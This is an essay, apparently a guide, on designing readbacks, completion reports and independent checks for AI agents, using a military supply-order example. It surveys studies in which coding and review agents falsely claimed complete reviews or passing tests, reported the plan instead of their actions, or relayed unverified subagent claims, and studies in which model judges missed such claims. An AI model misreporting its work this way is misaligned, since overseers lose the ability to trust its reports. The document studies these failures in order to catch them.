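| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Only 366 runs touched every file, so even if all of them truthfully claimed a complete review, more than half of all such claims were false. Stronger models didn't necessarily do better, since the small open Qwen model touched every file about as often as the leading American ones. Grok rarely made the false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it had missed, so a busy reader would still assume the review was complete.

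Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that touched every file missed 32 percent of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their reports disclosed that the review was incomplete.

These rates probably overstate what a tasker would see on easy jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the sets large and spread out the evidence for the defects, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. But the agents had working tools and were under no pressure to hide anything.

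A complete log of file reads also does not show whether the agent examined what it read. In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing one bad step. In some runs, the model restated the bad step correctly without mentioning the change, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The file had entered the model's input, so a check on file reads would have passed. A tasker can test for this by planting a known defect, as the researchers did, and seeing whether the review finds it.

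Smyth and colleagues, like Shin, suspect that training rewards convincing text, so a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims completion. They did not test this. OpenAI blamed similar grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and reported reducing these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Still, 94 percent of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

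### Reports compared with the log

Benchmarks don't show how agents report on work that someone wanted done. Two studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers gave coding agents real jobs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they could support. Claims of the second kind may be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower than 37 percent.

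They also examined cases where an agent withdrew a claim after a user objected. About 69 percent of these claims overstated success. In one session, a user reported missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. A list of edited files would have confirmed that the agent changed the code, but the agent had not tested whether the tables now existed. Sorting out such claims took users 4.3 more turns on average.

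Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used software to compare agents' reports with tool-call logs. Across 5,115 sessions, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Low coverage was to be expected, because a typical report made four claims about a session of 59 actions, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Such a report could not have covered more than about 7 percent of the actions, and a tasker would not want to read a 59-line report. What the reports left out matters more than how much they covered. Only about 5 percent of the claims concerned something the agent had not done.

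Some claims had no support in the agents' logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that lists unsent changes. A third reported creating a request numbered 117, but its log showed it only reading about existing work. An earlier session may have created that request, though a reader could not tell from the report.

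Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports follow the agent's plan or its actions when the two differ. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing or running a command. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report resembled the log. The further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, because it can take only a few values for a report with four claims. Even so, a supply officer should be wary of a report that matches the accepted plan exactly. If the truck left Route Birch halfway, the agent may still describe a drive along Birch.

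For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts, and 679 of them (10.3 percent) described an agent reporting actions that it had not taken. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. The 10.3 percent figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because people post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, so a headquarters that waits for complaints will hear mostly about minor failures.

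### Language models as judges

Nobody can compare every report with its log by hand, so Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several kinds of instructions. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64, reached after Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

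Advani attributes this to the judges treating confident language as evidence. The judges consistently rated agents that honestly reported failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. This is unsurprising, because an agent that admits failure has given the judge the answer. But a unit that ranks its agents by a judge's verdicts may end up preferring the ones that hide their failures.

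A simple classifier that used only words and word pairs did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that reviewers who check the most suspicious 10 percent of runs would catch 72 percent of the false successes using the classifier and 13 percent using the best judge. His precision figures imply that these two numbers come from different mixtures of runs, with false successes making up about 7 percent of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, reviewers checking only 10 percent could catch at most about 21 percent of them, even with a perfect judge. The classifier is still better, but by less than the comparison suggests. It also learned vocabulary specific to one trade, scoring below 0.7 when trained on airline messages and tested on retail, or the reverse, so it would need retraining on a headquarters'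 own reports.

Newer judges do much better on a narrower question. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report, the records of the work and a guide to the kinds of false claim they had found. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising sound and unsound reports. When asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it scored about 80. Yang and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the records it was given supported a sentence, whereas Advani's judges had to decide whether a task had succeeded, which the transcript doesn't always show. The model was also much stronger than Advani's, and no experiment separates the effect of the stronger model from that of the narrower question.

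Giving a judge the records does not always work well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not classify. It accepted 67 percent of a sample of 99, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36 percent. They published the disagreement and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, which is the right approach when nobody has tested a judge on the kind of report it will read.

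In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate the risk that a model's report will claim more than the model achieved. It uses the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it works, instead of the report's text. The classifier did modestly better than their best model judge. When the risk was high, the software prompted the agent to review its history and correct the report, which cut such claims by about 41 percent. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally give.

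A judge is most useful for claims that no database can confirm, such as whether the agent considered the escort's fuel, and is unnecessary where a record exists.

### Reports passed on from subagents

An agent with a large job can give parts of it to subagents, which are copies of a model with their own transcripts. The subagents report to the first agent, which writes the final report for the tasker. The first agent may have seen none of the tool results behind the claims it summarizes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

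Smyth and colleagues tested delegation by having six models do the same five reviews, 600 times with subagents required and 600 times with subagents forbidden. Software credited the first agent with everything its subagents read.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
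| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Taskers were better off with subagents overall, because misleading reviews fell from about 276 to about 183. But the last row, which applies to a smaller number of reviews, shows that when a review had a gap, taskers were less likely to hear of it. A likely reason is that the first agent can't disclose a gap that a subagent left out of its summary, though the experiment didn't test this.

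Small error rates also add up when an agent relays claims from others. Across Advani's runs, about 7 percent of claims of success were false. If a coordinating agent passes on ten such claims without checking them, and the errors are independent, its report will contain at least one false claim about half the time. A supply officer with ten checkpoints to fill would therefore find a report of "all delivered" wrong fairly often, even if each subagent seemed dependable.

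The harness holds every subagent's tool calls, so it can attach the results directly to the final report instead of passing them up through a chain of agents. A coordinating agent may still summarise the results, but the tasker can see them alongside the summary.

### What a report has to contain

The failures above suggest four things that a completion report needs, and in each case code can supply most of it.

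A completion report needs the order number, as the promise does. The number also lets the harness find the right job's log, so a claim such as "created request 117" can't pass if it refers to work from another session.

A completion report needs a status for each item, just as each part of an order needs its own code. "Done" and "not done" don't cover every case, because an agent may have carried out an item differently than ordered or may not know whether it succeeded. Yang and colleagues found many agent claims that the records neither confirmed nor contradicted. "Not checked" is the accurate status for those, and an agent that can choose it has less reason to guess.

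A completion report needs a list of what the agent did not do. Agents seldom volunteer this, so the harness should calculate it. For a review, the harness subtracts the files that reached the model from the files in the order. If nothing is missing, the field should read "none", so that the tasker can tell a complete job from a missing list. Taskers also have to accept honestly reported gaps without punishing them. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) describes a search in which models proposed solutions and software scored each one exactly. Keeping the best performers improved the solutions but did not make the models' accounts of them more accurate. A unit that keeps only the agents with the most completed orders may well get better work without more accurate reports.

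Finally, the report needs a value that the tasker can check and the place to find it. The harness should read the value after the action, from the system that holds it, and record the time. The value must also differ from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. "Cedar has 52 cases" proves little unless the officer knows that Cedar had 12 the day before.

For the supply order of 40 cases to Checkpoint Cedar by 0600, avoiding Route Amber, such a report might read as follows.

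| Item | Status | Value | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases of water | Done with a change | 36 cases | Cedar's signed receipt |
| Arrive by 0600 local time | Done | 0541 | Cedar's gate log |
| Stay off Route Amber | Not checked | No position from 0455 to 0520 | Vehicle tracker |
| Add the cases to Cedar's stock record | Not done | Unchanged since 14 October | Stock system |

An agent left to write its own message might well have sent "Water delivered to Cedar before 0600 via Route Birch." That message would have given the officer no reason to ask about the four missing cases or the 25 minutes without a position.

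Some evidence suggests that building reports from records works better than asking a model to write them. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) compared 63 reports that software assembled from agents' logs with reports that a model wrote when simply prompted. Scored against a reference prepared by people, the assembled reports averaged 0.816 and the model's reports averaged 0.061. The model's reports also got worse as the logs grew longer. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the scoring measured how well each report reproduced a structured account.

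The receipt from Cedar is the strongest entry in the table because someone other than the agent and its software counted the cases. It is also the closest equivalent in a supply order to Advani's telecom customers. The harness could also keep the order open until Cedar confirms.

### Reading the value back from the device

In *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)*, Li and Fan (2026) built this kind of checking into an agent that operates a network analyser, a laboratory instrument that measures how radio components pass and reflect signals. A language model turns a user's typed request, such as "Set the center frequency to 3 GHz," into a structured task, but it can't send commands to the instrument. Fixed software does that, using command sequences the researchers have already tested.

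After each action, the software checks the result by reading the setting back from the instrument, querying the instrument for errors or confirming that the data have the right form, depending on the action. It updates its own record of the instrument's state only if the check passes. If the check fails, it stops, marks the affected state as invalid and reports the failed step, the type of error and a suggested remedy. If the user needs a prose explanation, a model writes it afterwards from the checked records. The model could still introduce an error, so the records should stay visible beside the explanation.

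With each of two models, the system handled all 16 test tasks as its rules prescribed, including refusing to delete the instrument's calibration data. When one of the models wrote the commands itself, only eight of the 16 results were usable without human correction. The researchers graded those commands without running them, so the two figures come from different tests, but it is plausible that the system does better than the model alone.

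One of the 16 results shows what a readback can miss. The user asked for an output power of 25 dBm, but a safety rule limited the instrument to 10, which is about a thirtieth of the power requested because the scale is logarithmic. The planning software lowered the figure before any command went out, so a check that the instrument was set to 10 would pass. The results list the task as "Completed", the same status as tasks carried out as asked. Lowering the power was right, since too much could damage equipment. But the software has to compare the value it reads back with the original order as well as with its own revised plan, and the status should have been "done with a change: 10 dBm, not 25".

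A setting is also only what the instrument holds in memory, and it can differ from the power that leaves the socket, much as an aircraft's selected altitude can differ from its actual altitude. Li and Fan had a better check in another task, which asked the agent to work out the paths a radio signal had taken. They had connected the analyser to a second device that imitated three paths, with delays of 0, 200 and 500 nanoseconds. The agent's analysis software found delays of 0, 200.1 and 500.35 nanoseconds. The researchers could trust that answer because they had set the true values on the second device, which the agent did not control.

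## A complete tasking exchange with numbers

On the evening after the water delivery, Checkpoint Cedar asks for diesel for its generator, and the supply officer gives the job to an agent. The agent can use the dispatch software and a scheduler and read the base's gate log. The drive to Cedar takes about 90 minutes, so a truck must leave by 0330 to meet a 0500 deadline. The harness numbers the order 212 and divides it into two parts, the delivery and a warning. All times in the log are local.

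| Time | From | Message | State of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | Officer | "Send 12 cans of diesel to Checkpoint Cedar by 0500 tomorrow. Do not use Route Amber. Warn me if the truck has not left by 0330." | Issued |
| 2100 | Harness | "212 received." | Received |
| 2101 | Agent | "212 readback. Part 1: diesel, 12 cans, Checkpoint Cedar, by 16 October 0500 local (0200 UTC), not by Route Amber. Part 2: telephone you if the gate log shows no departure by 0330 local." | Read back |
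| 2102 | Officer | "212 readback correct." | Accepted |
| 2102 | Agent | "212 will comply, both parts. Alarm set for 0330 local." | Promised |
| 2103 | Harness | "212 part 1 needs release: truck 7, 12 cans of diesel, Cedar, leaving 0315." | Held |
| 2104 | Officer | "212 part 1 released." | Released |
| 0315 | Harness | "212 part 1: dispatch call run." | Under way |
| 0330 | Agent | "212 part 2: truck 7 left at 0319. No warning needed." | Part 2 reported done |
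| 0447 | Cedar's clerk | "212: signed for 12 cans." | Part 1 delivered |
| 0448 | Agent | "212 complete." | Reported done |
| 0448 | Harness | "212: receipt shows 12 of 12 at 0447. Gate log shows departure at 0319. Tracker shows no travel on Amber." | Checked |
| 0700 | Officer | "212 closed." | Closed |

The agent's messages can move the order to "read back", "promised" and "reported done". Only the officer can accept, release or close it, and the harness marks it "checked" only after comparing it with the receipt, the gate log and the vehicle tracker. If the agent wrote "212 closed", the order's state would not change. The 0330 message goes into the log without waking the officer, who has nothing to do between 2104 and the morning unless something goes wrong.

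### Five ways the exchange can go wrong

Suppose the readback gives the deadline as 0500 UTC, which is 0800 at the base. The officer answers "212 wrong: deadline. 0500 local." The order returns to "issued", and the agent must send a complete new readback, because it may alter another entry while correcting the deadline. The harness keeps the dispatch software locked in the meantime. If the second readback is also wrong, the officer would do better to give the job to the night clerk than to try a third wording.

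An agent without access to the gate log should answer, "212 part 1 will comply. Part 2 unable, no access to gate log." The delivery goes ahead, but the order can't close until somebody takes over the warning. The officer gives the warning to the night clerk as order 213, and the clerk reads it back.

The order never advances without a reply. If no readback arrives within two minutes, the harness sends 212 again under the same number, and after another two minutes it alerts the officer. If the officer never answers the readback, no truck leaves, and at 0200 the harness alerts the night clerk while there is still time to act. If Cedar hasn't signed by 0515, the order becomes "overdue" rather than "failed", because the truck may be at the gate while Cedar's network is down. The clerk therefore calls Cedar before anybody sends another truck.

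Cedar may sign for only 10 cans. The harness then marks the delivery "10 of 12", and the officer either accepts the shortfall or orders the missing two. That order needs a new number, 214, because the harness would ignore a repeat of 212 as a duplicate.

Finally, the agent may report "212 complete" when Cedar hasn't signed for anything. The order's status changes to "disputed", the officer's screen shows the claim beside the empty receipt, and the clerk calls Cedar. The agent may have mistaken the dispatch software's "request accepted" for confirmation of delivery. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake in a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026). It submitted a return on a shopping site, received a success response that the researchers had forged, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status.

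Telling the agent which of its steps failed only partly solves the problem. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that operate robots, agents claimed completion in 87.5 percent of failed attempts without such feedback and 81.2 percent with it. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75 percent, but the agents did not succeed any more often. The harness therefore has to check Cedar's receipt as well as the list of successful tool calls.

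### How many errors get through

The inputs below are assumptions, and a unit should replace them with its own measurements. Suppose the agent misreads 2 percent of orders, the readback reveals 90 percent of the misreadings, and the checker catches 80 percent of those revealed. The agent then carries out 0.56 percent of orders wrongly, since 0.02 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.0056.

Out of 10,000 orders, the agent misreads 200. The readback shows 180 of these errors, and the checker catches 144. That leaves 56 misread orders, including 36 that the checker missed in the readback and 20 that the readback didn't show. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

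| Assumption changed | Misread orders that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56% |
| Agent misreads 10 percent of orders | 2.8% |
| Readback reveals only 60 percent of misreadings | 1.04% |
| Checker catches only 30 percent of what it could see | 1.46% |
| Checker catches everything it could see | 0.2% |

Busy approach controllers caught 30 percent of wrong numbers, so 80 percent may be too high for a tired officer. The 2 percent error rate may also be too low for the agent, given how often models lost an item when extracting controllers' instructions. Even a perfect checker leaves an error rate of 0.2 percent, which only a better readback, such as one that must name the time zone, can reduce.

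The completion report needs its own calculation. Suppose 10 percent of tasks fail and the agent reports 45 percent of those failures as done. Then 4.5 percent of all tasks are false successes, and the officer closes them unless there is a check. If a check of the system's state catches 95 percent of the false successes, 0.225 percent of all tasks remain falsely reported as done. If the agent reports every real success as done, about one in 21 "done" reports is false before the check and about one in 400 after it.

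The 45 percent comes from Advani's airline tasks, and other tests give very different figures. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 71 percent. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which has agents write code to control a robot, gave three setups 75 attempts each. They reported 70, 37 and 29 percent of their failures. In the rest, they either claimed success or ended without a claim.

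| Share of failures reported as done | Where the figure comes from | Falsely closed, no check | Falsely closed, 95 percent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Advani, telecom | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| 45% | Advani, airline | 4.5% | 0.225% |
| 71% | *RUIBench*, Codex | 7.1% | 0.35% |
| 82% | *RUIBench*, Claude Code | 8.2% | 0.41% |

The 95 percent assumes a check against a reliable record such as Cedar's receipt. A model that judges the evidence itself may do worse. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. At those rates, the 4.5 percent would fall only to about 1.3 or 0.9 percent. Still, it is encouraging that a second look at the same images caught most of the false claims.

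The state check does not catch misread orders. If the agent read 12 cans as 2 and the officer accepted the readback, Cedar's receipt for two cans would match the accepted order. Ignoring a small overlap, about 56 misread orders and 22 false successes in 10,000 would close as correct. A unit that already has a good state check should therefore improve its readbacks next.

### When the checker shares the agent's errors

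The 80 percent catch rate applies only when the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, as when the checker is the officer who knows which time zone they meant. A second model that also takes 0500 as UTC shares the agent's misreading. The table's figures are based on the checker catching 80 percent of the visible misreadings it doesn't share and none of those it does.

| Visible misreadings that the checker shares | Visible misreadings caught | Misread orders that get through |
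|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.56% |
| A quarter | 60% | 0.92% |
| Half | 40% | 1.28% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 1.64% |
| All | 0% | 2% |

A checker can share many of the agent's errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' choices of the better of two answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, against about 8 percent if their errors were independent. A checker that shared the agent's misreadings to this extent would catch about 40 percent of them, and 1.28 percent of orders would be misread without being caught. Choosing between two answers is a different task from comparing a readback with an order, so this is only an indication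 of what a unit might find.

A model from another company is not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Using a different type of judge didn't help much either in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge, even when instructed to pay attention to scope and negation. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but the result is still a reason to be careful with orders that contain a ban.

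Small open models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small model would catch about 55 percent of a frontier model's errors, more than another frontier model would, but it would also object to about a third of the correct answers. Mixing the two kinds doubled the amount of independent information in a panel of judges but did not always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed panel had the best majority vote, but in their main test it was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges alone.

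A map, a list of open checkpoints or the officer's own memory of what they wanted is more independent than any second model. The check of the system's state also needs an independent source. Suppose that for one order in five, the harness compares the agent's claim with a stock record that the agent filled in. The check can't catch false claims on those orders, so the share of falsely closed tasks rises from 0.225 to 1.08 percent.

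### Testing the checker with planted errors

A unit can measure the 80 percent by planting errors, as it can for requests to release an action. Occasionally, the harness changes one entry in a correct readback and shows the altered version to the checker as if the agent had sent it. The harness records the checker's answer, discards the altered version and shows the real one.

If the checker catches 80 of 100 altered readbacks, the 95 percent interval for its true catch rate runs from about 71 to 87 percent. The method used to calculate this interval produces a range that includes the true rate in about 95 percent of such tests. With the other assumptions unchanged, 0.72 percent of orders would get through at the low end of the interval and 0.44 percent at the high end. Catching 320 of 400 would narrow the interval to about 76 to 84 percent.

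A checker's overall catch rate can hide a weakness on one type of error. If 20 of the 100 readbacks are missing a ban and the checker catches 16 of them, the interval for that error is about 58 to 92 percent, which is too wide to be useful. Missing conditions seem harder for models to catch than wrong numbers, so a unit should plant more of them. It should also test the checker on unaltered readbacks, because a checker that rejected everything would catch all 100 errors.

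A human checker who sees 30 readbacks a night, with one in 20 altered, needs about 67 nights to see 100 planted errors. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but it would also teach the officer to expect them, which would make the measured rate better than the real one. If the checker is a model, a unit can run the whole test in an afternoon on copies of old orders.

Randomly planted errors don't measure how often the checking model makes the same mistakes as the agent. The model may catch every planted 14 that should be 40 and still approve every deadline in the wrong time zone, because it makes that mistake itself. The best errors to plant are the agent's own past misreadings, which the unit can collect from corrected readbacks and from deliveries that went wrong.

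Forged results test the other end of the exchange. In a training copy of the dispatch software, the harness can return "delivered" for a truck that never left, to test whether the false report is caught. In the study with the forged shopping site response, researchers planted other faults too. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared completion in 99 to 100 percent of the runs with planted faults, and 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65 percent of runs, but more than half of those had failed. The researchers built these tasks to be hard, so the figures are not rates for ordinary work. They do suggest that an agent that has passed many ordinary tests may still fail one with forged results.

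The tests should continue after the agent improves. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that unreliable automation adds to people's workload, while reliable automation can leave them less aware of the situation and slower to respond to alerts. An officer who caught 80 percent of the errors in October may catch a smaller share by spring because they have seen so few.

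### Delay and attention

Order 212 waited four minutes for the officer, but its delivery was almost eight hours away, so the delay hardly mattered. The demand on the officer's attention matters more. If the officer needs 20 seconds to check a readback, 20 to release the action and 10 to close the order, 30 orders a night take 25 minutes and 300 take more than four hours.

*Data-Linked Pilot Reply Time on Controller Workload and Communication* (Prinzo, 2001) tested how slow replies affect air traffic controllers. Eight controllers handled the same simulated traffic twice, once with immediate data link replies and once with replies that came about 11 seconds late. On a standard NASA questionnaire, they rated their workload at about 45 with immediate replies and 50 with late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few controllers. They took about two seconds longer to send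 a message by data link than by voice, but the messages were more accurate. Some controllers also prepared a message early and dealt with another aircraft until it was time to send it.

Waiting seems to be a small burden if the tasker can do something else meanwhile, but watching a second channel may be a larger one. Prinzo cites a review that found almost no significant effect of data link on workload, but also notes that controllers in Auckland estimated it had raised their workload by about 40 percent with no extra traffic. An earlier simulation by Prinzo found a higher workload when controllers used voice and data link together. A headquarters could reduce the burden of watching two channels by showing every agent's orders on one screen, with those that need an answer at the top.

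Medical teams use closed loops in emergencies, where the evidence for them is mixed. El-Shafy and colleagues found that staff finished closed-loop orders sooner in children's resuscitations, but only 26 percent of the orders had a closed loop. Closed loops also help an agent less than a trauma team, because an order to an agent already names its receiver.

In *Closed-loop communication during out-of-hospital resuscitation*, Marzuki, Rohde and colleagues (2020) studied 20 real cardiac arrests that paramedics in Edinburgh had recorded with body cameras. The team leaders had trained in closed-loop communication, but in the first five minutes only 18 of 676 directives (2.7 percent) got a reply and then a confirmation from the speaker. Another 113 got only a reply. Marzuki and colleagues argue that a full loop is often unnecessary when the speaker can see the result, as when a leader says "raise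 his arms" and sees the arms go up. They found no verbal sign that the shorter exchanges had caused harm, though audio from 20 cases could easily miss it.

The supply officer has a similar view only if the screen shows the system's actual state. A changed entry on a delivery list can replace a reply, but the officer still needs one when the screen doesn't show whether a truck is on Route Amber.

StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, warns that closed-loop communication takes time and may add to workload, and that a team in which everyone used it could become overloaded and delay treatment. People also lapse in using it. PSNet's *Safety gaps in medical team communication* (2022) summarises a study of a cardiac laboratory where staff still gave incomplete orders and replies after five years of education, feedback and accountability. A software harness can prevent such lapses by refusing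 to run an order that has no accepted readback, but it can't make the officer read the readback before accepting it.

Code can compare Cedar's receipt with the order in a moment and alert the officer only when they differ. Where no record exists, a classifier can choose which reports a person should read. Advani's classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge. When it flagged one run in ten, half of the flagged runs were false alarms. At that rate, a unit that closes 300 such jobs a day would read 30 reports and might find about 15 false reports among them.

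### Which orders merit the full loop

At the assumed rates, checking readbacks catches 144 misreadings in 10,000 orders, or about one in 69. At 20 seconds per check, the officer spends about 23 minutes for each misreading caught. That time is well spent if the misreading would send a truck and its crew to the wrong checkpoint, but not if it would produce a badly arranged summary that the officer can quickly reject.

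The table applies this to five orders. The full loop suits actions that are hard to undo, affect other people, or could go wrong without the tasker noticing in time.

| Order | Readback | Release | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Cedar's diesel stock | No | No | Show the record and its date |
| Draft tomorrow's delivery list | No | No | Code compares it with the open orders |
| Warn the officer at 0330 | Yes | No | Entry in the scheduler, then the call itself |
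| Send diesel to Cedar | Yes | Yes | Cedar's signed receipt |
| Block hostile network addresses overnight | Yes, of the limits | Once, for the whole night | The firewall's own list of blocked addresses |

Easy tasks need the final check too. In the simulated apps that Advani studied, agents reported 88 percent of their failures on the easiest tasks as successes, compared with 70 percent on the hardest. They probably fail easy tasks less often, but those failures are more likely to go unnoticed.

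For a single order, a loop like this mostly preserves the speed for which people use agents. If an agent cuts a 20-minute report to 90 seconds, the staff still save more than 17 minutes after a 50-second loop. Delay is a much bigger problem when there are many orders. An officer with 300 a night either spends four hours on them or starts to approve them unread, which leaves the unit with the delay but not the protection.

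However, one accepted order can cover many actions. An analyst defending a network can't approve every address that an agent blocks during an attack, but can read back and release the limits once: block only outside addresses, never block the medical supply system, and block no more than 200 addresses in an hour. Code can enforce each limit as fast as the agent acts, leaving the analyst to focus on the limits and any action that would break them.

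This doesn't help when an action is urgent, can't be undone, and falls outside any limit anyone could write down beforehand. Suppose an infected computer also tracks the hospital's blood supply. Waiting for a person may let the attack spread, while disconnecting the computer may delay a transfusion. The staff should decide before the attack which risk to take and which clerk should telephone the hospital. Blocks on ordinary addresses can expire after 30 minutes unless the analyst renews them, which limits the harm from a wrong block.
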